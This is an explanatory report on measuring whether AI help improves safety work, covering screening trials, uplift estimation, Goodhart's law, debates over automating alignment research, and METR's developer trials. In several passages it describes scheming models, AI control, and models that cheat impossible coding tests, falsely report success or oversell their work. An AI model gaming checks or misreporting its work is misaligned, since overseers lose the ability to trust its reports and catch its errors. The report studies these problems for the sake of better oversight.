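# Measuring whether AI assistance improves safety work

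## What it means for AI to improve safety work

Safety work means finding, preventing or correcting dangerous faults. AI systems now help auditors search other AI models for hidden or unintended goals, reviewers check code and analyses that AI systems have written, and radiologists read scans. They also help researchers run experiments on how to make models behave as their developers intend, a field known as alignment research. In some of this research, AI agents called automated alignment researchers propose, run and refine experiments by themselves. This report includes medical screening because radiologists have tested AI help in large trials, and because doctors eventually learn about many of the tumours that screening missed, whereas people who audit AI models rarely find out what they missed.

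Showing that AI assistance changes safety work is fairly easy, but the change may not make anything safer. Researchers who study workplace accidents had already met the same problem. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. They argue that evidence of the activity takes the place of evidence of the result, because the result is extremely difficult to measure. They do not conclude that the activity is worthless, because an organisation that did none of it could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not get on with its main business.

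It is hard to measure whether AI improves safety work partly because harm is rare and arrives late. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, randomly assigned women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 of these women. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of ratios that fit the data)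 of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it could not establish a decrease. This result required over 100,000 women and more than four years from the first enrolment to the end of follow-up, and interval cancers are only a stand-in for serious illness and death.

Harm from AI models can also stay invisible. A missed tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, but a model's hidden goal may have no noticeable effect until the right conditions arise. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than AI capabilities because researchers cannot easily tell whether safety is improving if a system tries to hide its misbehaviour. They add that defects in a scientific paper may be discovered only long after publication, which is a problem for alignment research because its product is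 often a paper.

### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much better or worse people do a task with AI help available than they would have done it without. Most of the difficulty in measuring it comes from estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI help. An audit team that used AI and found many flaws has not yet shown any uplift, since it might have found as many alone.

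Statisticians have a compact notation for this, the potential-outcomes framework. Let Y_i(AI) stand for the result of task i with AI help and Y_i(no AI) for the result of the same task without it. The uplift for task i is then:

Y_i(AI) − Y_i(no AI)

For any single task, we can observe only one of the two terms, Y_i(AI) and Y_i(no AI). Suppose task i is the audit of a particular model and Y is the number of serious flaws found. If the team uses AI and finds 40, then Y_i(AI) is 40 and Y_i(no AI) is unknown. The team can't find it by repeating the audit without AI, because they now know where the flaws are. A second team could do the audit without AI, but then the difference between the two results mixes the effect of the AI with the difference between the teams.

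Evaluators usually estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. In a randomised trial, researchers assign many tasks or people to AI or no AI by chance. The groups then differ only by luck and by the AI, so the mean result in the AI group minus the mean in the other group estimates the average of Y_i(AI) − Y_i(no AI). An annex to the Magenta Book, the UK government's manual on evaluation, similarly describes using an unaffected group as a proxy for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the affected group without the intervention. But an average can hide large differences between cases. If AI help improves ninety audits slightly and ruins ten, the mean may still rise, and in safety work those ten may be the ones that matter. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore asks evaluators to establish not only whether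 an intervention had effects and how large they were, but also how and why they occurred.

The notation also assumes that "AI" and "no AI" each mean something definite. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and the choice of a no-AI comparison came up as a central problem. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot existed, so any measured effect of Copilot is relative to some earlier tool. In safety work, the choice of comparison can determine whether AI appears to help. Automated researchers can produce more experiments and code than people have time to read, and for much of that material the realistic alternative to AI-assisted review may be no review. An assistant that does worse than a careful human reviewer would still be better than no review.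 Whether that counts as positive uplift depends on what the organisation would have done without the assistant.

The word "uplift" is a little unfortunate because it suggests that the effect is always an improvement, but in the sense of the formula above, uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral "treatment effect" instead. The same paper notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift to the harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out with AI, while OpenAI has used the word for gains from one model version to the next. Despite these problems, "uplift" is still in use.

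### Speed, volume, approval and harm avoided

Y still needs a meaning, and people who report that AI has improved their safety work may have any of four outcomes in mind.

Speed is the easiest improvement to record, such as when a team finishes an audit in one week instead of two or a radiologist reads more scans in a morning. But Chan and colleagues caution that time spent is a poor guide to quality, and that a researcher may spend fewer hours on a task but more mental effort reviewing the AI's output. People's own estimates of how much faster they work are even less reliable. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed.

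Volume means the quantity of output, such as flaws reported, experiments run or pages reviewed. More output sometimes improves safety, but it also creates more to check. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight people achieve. A company could double the code it reviews and still fall behind if its AI systems triple the code they write.

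Approval means that a reviewer, manager or regulator judges the work to be good. Safety engineers have particular reason to distrust it. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe how safety activities can provide unwarranted assurance, and they find this both in hindsight analyses of accidents and in everyday practice. AI help may well make the problem worse, because a language model can make a weak analysis read like a strong one. A reviewer who scores clarity and thoroughness will then give an audit higher marks even if it found nothing new.

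The ultimate goal of safety work is to remove flaws and avoid harm. Some flaws would never have hurt anyone, but removing flaws still comes much closer to avoiding harm than the other outcomes do. One way to measure whether flaws are removed is to follow work after it has passed review. Chan and colleagues propose that companies take random samples of AI-generated output and record whether a human reviewed each item, how far AI assisted the review, what defects emerged, how severe they were, and whether they surfaced during review, afterwards or only in production. They acknowledge that this method counts only the defects that somebody eventually catches, and that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

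These outcomes can change by very different amounts in the same study. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut the screen-reading workload in the MASAI trial by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29%. Interval cancers fell from 93 to 82, or about 12%, and only this difference could be explained by chance. All three figures are favourable, and the trial is among the better evidence that AI can help in safety work. But the workload figure on its own shows only a gain in efficiency, and the detection figure on its own shows a benefit to patients only if the additional tumours would have done harm.

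### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI model contains 50 serious flaws, 40 easy to find and 10 hard. One group of auditors takes 20 days to examine the model without AI, and an equally skilled group takes 10 days with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws found (of 40) | 28 | 38 |
| Hard flaws found (of 10) | 6 | 2 |
| All flaws found (of 50) | 34 | 40 |
| Easy flaws missed | 12 | 2 |
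| Hard flaws missed | 4 | 8 |
| Days taken | 20 | 10 |

The group aided by AI finished in half the time and found 40 flaws, while the unaided group found 34. It found 4 flaws a day rather than 1.7, and left 10 in the model rather than 16. A manager who received both reports would probably approve the aided group's more readily, because it is longer and came sooner. The aided group did worse only on hard flaws, finding 2 and missing 8, while the unaided group found 6 and missed 4. Its extra speed did not make up for this, since it found 0.2 hard flaws a day and the unaided group found 0.3.

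Whether the AI made the model safer therefore depends on how much more harm a hard flaw does than an easy one. If each missed easy flaw does 1 unit of harm and each missed hard flaw does w, the unaided audit leaves 12 + 4w units of harm and the aided audit leaves 2 + 8w. These are equal when w is 2.5. Above that, the aided audit leaves the model more dangerous than the unaided audit does, even though it was faster and found more flaws.

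Later testing can reverse the verdict even if all flaws are equally harmful. Suppose that routine testing after the audit catches nine in ten of the remaining easy flaws and none of the hard ones. On average, 5.2 flaws then remain after the unaided audit and testing (1.2 easy and 4 hard), compared with 8.2 after the aided audit and testing (0.2 easy and 8 hard). The AI mostly found flaws that later testing would have caught anyway, so the counterfactual should include that testing.

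However, the AI saved the auditors ten days. If they spent those days looking for hard flaws by hand, they might match or overtake the unaided group on hard flaws within the same 20 days. They might instead move on to the next model. Or, as Chan and colleagues point out about researchers' time in general, the company might use the time to make its systems more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. A study that ends when the audit report is finished cannot show which of these happens.

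In a real audit, unlike in this example, nobody would know that there are 50 flaws in total. Auditors could count only the flaws they found, so they couldn't fill in the rows for missed flaws. They could still see that the number of hard flaws found fell from 6 to 2, but only if they had an unaided audit of the same model for comparison and sorted the findings by difficulty.

### Validity, proxies and Goodhart's law

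Researchers distinguish three kinds of validity, and a study like this can fall short on any of them. Construct validity is whether the study's measure and treatment represent what they are meant to. The invented audit has a construct validity problem if "flaws found" is meant to represent safety, because the count went up while the hard flaws stayed in. Internal validity is whether the AI help caused the difference the study found. It suffers when auditors in the no-AI group quietly consult a chatbot, or when the AI provider updates the model halfway through and only some participants get the new version. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks, models and times. A trial in which students look for simple bugs with last year's model may provide little evidence about specialists looking for a concealed goal with this year's.

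Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-identified causal effect on a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". Even a perfectly run randomised trial of the audit above would give such an answer if its outcome were flaws found per day.

Nobody can measure avoided harm directly, so every study has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The most common proxy in AI safety is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that these scores are often two steps removed from what they are meant to measure, because researchers first turn an abstract idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number,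 which typically comes from another AI model or an automated labeller. Only 79 of the benchmarks in that review (38%) explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Some benchmarks may not measure their intended subject at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. An AI assistant that helped a team raise its model's BBQ accuracy might therefore have improved the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

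A proxy can be sound at first and become less reliable once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a laboratory rewarded audit teams for the number of flaws they found per day, its auditors and tools would soon specialize in finding easy flaws.

How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses what happens to a true goal G as one selects more strictly for high values of a proxy M, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually reflects real quality, and selecting for higher scores remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and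 further selection gains nothing. In the worst case the correlation turns negative, and further selection lowers the expected value of G.

The worry with AI-assisted safety work is how strongly it can optimize for a score. A human team might try five versions of an audit method and keep the one that scores best, while an automated system can try five thousand. If the scoring has a rare, large error, the automated system is much more likely to find a version that exploits it and to select that version.

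## Theoretical reasons why apparent progress can mislead

Goodhart's law concerns work that has a score, but many of the most important conclusions in alignment research rest on expert judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could therefore produce a large body of convincing research that leads a company to release a dangerous system, even if no agent sabotages the work.

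### How errors could survive review

The paper criticises a leading plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. Under this plan, a company first builds agents that can do practical alignment research and confirms that they are not scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help researchers study the next generation of agents. If that generation seems safe, it helps study its own successors, and people hand over more of the research with each generation.

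Each round must end with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. For the plan to work, the estimate must show a low risk and be calibrated. If a company puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred systems, about one should be scheming.

Some of the work behind such an assessment, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, is crisp, meaning it has a clear standard of success. Other work is fuzzy, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well. Fuzziness alone is not a problem, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

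They think two of these tasks matter most. The first is to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the real system. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models with a deliberately introduced fault. The second task is to combine many such results into a single probability.

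If people are systematically wrong about these tasks, agents that learn from human feedback will pick up the same errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them. An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty, because whoever combines the studies may misjudge how much their uncertainties overlap. Either way, the company doesn't know that it has failed, whereas if its researchers had found no solution, it would know not to go ahead.

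Crisp work offers only partial protection, because it involves many small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read the transcripts and what to report.

Current models make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations of two models from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes models that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger, harder tasks. But people noticed these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch. The theory depends on the errors becoming harder to catch as the tasks become harder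 to check.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Human researchers make hidden errors too, so the argument needs a reason to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

The first reason is optimisation for approval. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so it removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the rest. If judges notice most coding errors but few mistakes in interpreting results, training will produce cleaner code and better-looking papers, but the interpretations may be as unreliable as before. Training for approval has misled human judges in experiments, which suggests that this concern is realistic. Human scientists also write to please referees and funders, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI systems to be stronger.

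AI agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. This seems to be the most fixable of the five problems, because a reviewer who has seen one such leak can write an automatic check for the next. Subtler leaks would be harder to fix, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight cues that a human reviewer would probably not check for.

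The volume of research can also make apparent progress misleading. More research contains more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more of them. A large body of studies can also contain complicated overlaps that nobody notices. A company could limit the volume by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but it would have to trust the agent's choice.

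Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data. This problem applies less to today's research than to future work on superintelligence.

Finally, the outputs of AI agents may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because many agents may be copies of one model and even different models may have similar training. Agents may eventually invent the metrics that other agents optimise, and a flaw in one of those metrics would then affect every study that used it.

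### What correlation does to a hundred studies

A standard statistical formula gives an idea of how much correlation matters. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and that the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent studies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the result is n, so every study counts in full. With 100 studies and ρ = 0.2, the result is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8.

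The number is so low because the studies share part of their error. Averaging many studies cancels out the separate parts of their errors but doesn't shrink the shared part, so the effective number of studies approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows.

| Correlation ρ | 10 studies count as | 100 studies count as | 1,000 studies count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
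| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.2, a laboratory that used AI to go from 100 studies to 1,000 would gain almost no information. It would gain far more by making the original 100 studies less alike, since reducing ρ to 0.05 would make them as informative as 16.8 independent studies. If it treated the 100 studies as independent at ρ = 0.2, its true margin of error would be about 4.6 times as wide as it calculated.

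Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate ρ, so 0.2 is only an illustration. In their example of how correlation could arise, ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. To use invented numbers, suppose that the probability of scheming was 50% before the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, some fifty times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistakes.

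A single ρ may not capture how papers actually depend on one another. A group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

People can discount overlapping evidence only if they know it overlaps. If they discount it by the right amount, the overlap wastes effort but does not create false confidence.

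### Why correction may come too late

Scientists have often been collectively wrong and recovered. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century but abandoned it because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm, and physicists could keep running experiments until they found the error.

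In alignment research, a mistake may not show up until the system is released. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients. Developers who want an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with a virtual trading account, then using a real one, and eventually letting the system run a company. If the system fails, they lose money but can try again. Alignment researchers can also start with safe tests, but they cannot release a misaligned superintelligence and correct it afterwards.

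How serious this is depends partly on how much more capable each generation is than the last. If the increases are small, a mistaken assessment might cause only a minor incident while people can still respond. A reader who commented on Griffin's essay found it reassuring that AI progress had been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Griffin also treats continuity as a possible crux. However, small increases help only if the fault appears early, and it would not in a model that behaves well until it has a realistic chance of taking control.

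*Automation collapse* (2024) argues that relying on tests to avoid difficult judgements saves less human work than it seems to. Under this approach, AI agents would invent new training methods, and people would keep the methods whose models behaved well in tests. If people check only the test results, their confidence depends on the claim that the tests would catch any unsafe model the agents might produce. Somebody has to justify that claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case has to deal with known problems, such as questions that people reliably get wrong, or flaws that an AI system can detect but cannot demonstrate to a human. The "collapse" in the title is that the whole arrangement of agents and tests is, in effect, a safety method designed by people, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other.

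People could instead check the agents' reasoning about why a new method should work. But they would have to follow novel scientific arguments written by AI, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail at this. *Automation collapse* accepts that automation might still make research much faster. However, even many new methods that pass a test are weak evidence of safety until someone shows that the test is good enough.

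### Plausible but worthless research

Some safety researchers focus on AI systems that deliberately deceive people. Research on "AI control", for example, looks for safeguards that would prevent unacceptable harm even if a model tried to get around them. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that deliberate deception is not the most likely cause of disaster. On this view, the first AI systems capable of transforming research will probably not cause a catastrophe themselves. The greater danger comes from stronger systems built later, and the early systems fail mainly by not solving the later systems' alignment problems.

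In the scenario Wentworth considers typical, a laboratory asks an early AI system for a way to align superintelligence and receives "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the proposal without building a superintelligence. The laboratory believes it has a solution and goes ahead.

Several of Wentworth's variations show how ordinary checks could fail. The system might produce clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. If the researchers ask it to criticise its own proposal, they may get subtly flawed reassurance, because an argument that convinces a few particular people is easier to find than a real solution. They might also correctly establish that the system is not scheming, and then trust a solution that doesn't work. In other variations, the research is sound but the company implements a simplified, useless version of it, a failure that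 a study measuring only research quality would miss.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that this was a reasonable account of its limitations but a very unconvincing reason to give it less than, say, 20% of safety effort. Shlegeris thought that preventing scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research was robustly valuable. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement, over how likely scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not argued it out. Neither offers data on how often each failure would occur, so the claim that slop is more likely remains a judgement. Still, Wentworth is right that a model can pass every test for sabotage and produce worthless research.

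### Checking the work and checking how it was made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. Output-focused evaluation means examining the work itself, as when someone reads a string theory textbook and tries to follow the claims. Process-focused evaluation means examining what produced the work, such as the professors' reputations and the quality of the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two. For example, a manager's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has hidden. It may still be enough if the manager also has good reason to believe the employee hides nothing.

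People can extend output-focused evaluation with help from AI, an approach known as scalable oversight. They can divide a difficult question into easier parts, have AI systems argue opposing sides, or train AI systems to imitate careful human judges and then use them to evaluate far more work. They can also evaluate a few items very thoroughly and train a cheaper system to reproduce the verdicts. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques will always be enough. A large crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated it for them. But he is considering AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, and its work should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's.

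Process-focused evaluation depends on learning how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model can also manage level 3. Researchers can add to this evidence by examining the model's internals, and even ruling out certain kinds of active deception would help. A scheming model could deliberately do well on the levels people check, so Carlsmith thinks detecting and preventing scheming is especially important here.

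Bowkis and colleagues also regard scalable oversight and the study of generalisation as the leading candidates, but they see gaps in both. When people divide up a safety assessment, some of the parts still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the real one. Existing oversight methods also have no satisfactory way to combine the parts when they are correlated probabilities. Nobody can directly measure whether a skill has generalised to a task they cannot grade. In Carlsmith's example, the step from level 1 to level 2 is informative about level 3 only if the step from level 2 to level 3 is sufficiently similar.

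Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that is easier to evaluate. He thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments constrain what researchers can believe and people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Researchers could use a large supply of automated experimental research to test and improve oversight methods, which would then help people evaluate the conceptual work.

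This would answer much of the objection, but Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is itself partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without major conceptual advances, at least for the first AI systems that match the best human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this step to go wrong.

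### Alignment work that people can grade

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks automation may not have to wait for a solution to hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists areas where progress is already measurable. In one, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and calculate how much of the performance gap between them the method closes. In another, an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour in a model and a separate AI judge scores the result. For other areas, researchers could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat.

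Anthropic has put some of this into practice. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on agents that worked on a scored problem, and the company has defined a metric for each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and power seeking. Leike also reports that measurement has helped with released models. After Anthropic added training data aimed at one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the measured rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was still there when Leike wrote in January 2026.

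Leike gives two further reasons for optimism. The first is that researchers only need to build an automated researcher as good as themselves, and they should be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He had argued in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that checking work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. The second is that agents with poor research taste can compensate by trying many ideas, filtering the results and replicating the most interesting ones many times.

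These are good reasons to expect AI to help with a large part of alignment research, but weaker reasons to trust an overall safety assessment. Repeating a study with the same model averages out random errors but not shared ones, as the correlation formula shows. An AI auditor and an AI judge may also have the same blind spots as the model they examine. Leike himself calls automated auditing very imperfect, though the best alignment measure available, and says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He also warns that current methods rely on people understanding what models do, and that many of these methods will not work the same way once people can no longer understand it.

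### The comparison with human research

People also overstate results, share assumptions and approve of papers whose conclusions they like. Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an automated researcher should meet. Hidden errors in AI-generated research therefore do not show that AI has made things worse. The uplift depends on what people would have produced in the same time without AI, which might be very little. Carlsmith argues for automation largely on these grounds, because human researchers are scarce and slow, and AI may soon speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

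But human research has some protections that automation could weaken. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is sincerely trying to get the right answer, and Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. Human groups also work separately, make different mistakes and criticise one another. A reader who replied to Leike's essay argues that science is trustworthy mainly for this reason, and that a field relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. A laboratory could recover some of it by using models from several developers and keeping some human teams independent, although models trained on similar data would still tend to make similar mistakes.

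### Which premises researchers could test

Researchers can test several of these premises now using tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for experts, who can supply the right answer. They also suggest completed projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends.

With such tasks, they could test whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones. Reviewers would receive human and AI work on the same problems, without knowing which was which, and the experimenters would compare the share of serious errors the reviewers caught in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show what kinds of error get past reviewers, although errors an agent hides on purpose may differ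 from those it makes by accident.

Experimenters could also measure correlation by giving the same questions to copies of one model, to models from different developers and to separate human teams, then counting how often members of each group make the same mistakes. This would replace the illustrative 0.2 with an estimate, at least for the kinds of question tested. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing how well agents predict correlated events, which would show whether they can combine overlapping evidence correctly.

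The claim that correction will come too late is much harder to test, because it depends on how suddenly future systems gain dangerous abilities. Nobody can yet observe how people would judge arguments beyond all human understanding, either. Experiments in which non-experts judge expert arguments are only a rough substitute, because an expert can still say who was right. If reviewers in such experiments caught AI errors as often as human errors, that would be evidence against Bowkis and colleagues' theory for current systems and solved problems. It would be weaker evidence about an assessment of a more capable system, where no expert knows the answer.

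## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

Finding out how often AI help misleads people requires measurement. Randomised trials measure uplift more directly than other methods, and researchers have run them with programmers, laboratory novices and data analysts. Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned alignment or safety researchers to work with or without AI. Any lessons for safety work therefore have to come from trials of other work, and how far they apply depends on how those trials were set up.

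### METR's first trial of programmers

The best-known trial ran between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

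Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

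The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip. This was important because AI can raise the number of lines of code or completed tasks, which some earlier studies had counted, without more work getting done. People may write wordier code or split one job into several. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

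Becker and colleagues measured time instead. Their effect S is a percentage change, so a negative value means that AI saved time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, average completion time was 34% longer with AI before any adjustment. But the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After correcting for this, the estimated increase was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

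The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes with it, later thought they had needed 48, and actually needed about 71. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

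The developers misjudged the difference AI made, even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). Everyday experience does little to correct the mistake, because developers never see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about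 the code. The evidence was unclear for ten others, including the possibility that developers traded speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort. The trial was too small to settle which explanations mattered most.

The 19% figure is now a historical result, because models have improved so much since the study. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. In March 2025, the leading models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the equivalent task length for public models at up to 27 hours. The gap between the developers' beliefs about AI's effect and the measured effect may have changed less, because their difficulty in imagining how the work would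 have gone without AI did not come from the weakness of the tools.

### Why the repeat gave a weak answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI changed the time tasks took by −18% for returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new developers (−15% to +9%). Both estimates are time savings, but both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

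METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger. By late 2025, many developers relied on AI agents, and an increasing share did not want to do half of their work without them. Those who took part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

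Withholding even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the saving is 5%.

Not every problem with the trial biases the estimate in this direction:

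| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI decline to take part | Too small |
| Participants withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand | Too small |
| METR cuts pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, if the cut mainly drives away people who dislike working without AI |
| Participants leave no-AI tasks unfinished | Probably too small, if they drop the slowest ones |
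| Participants do other work while an agent runs | Either way, depending on which minutes they count |
| The finished work differs in quality | Either way, depending on which version is better |
| Participants pick tasks that suit AI | Possibly too large as a measure of value, if they would not otherwise have bothered with those tasks |

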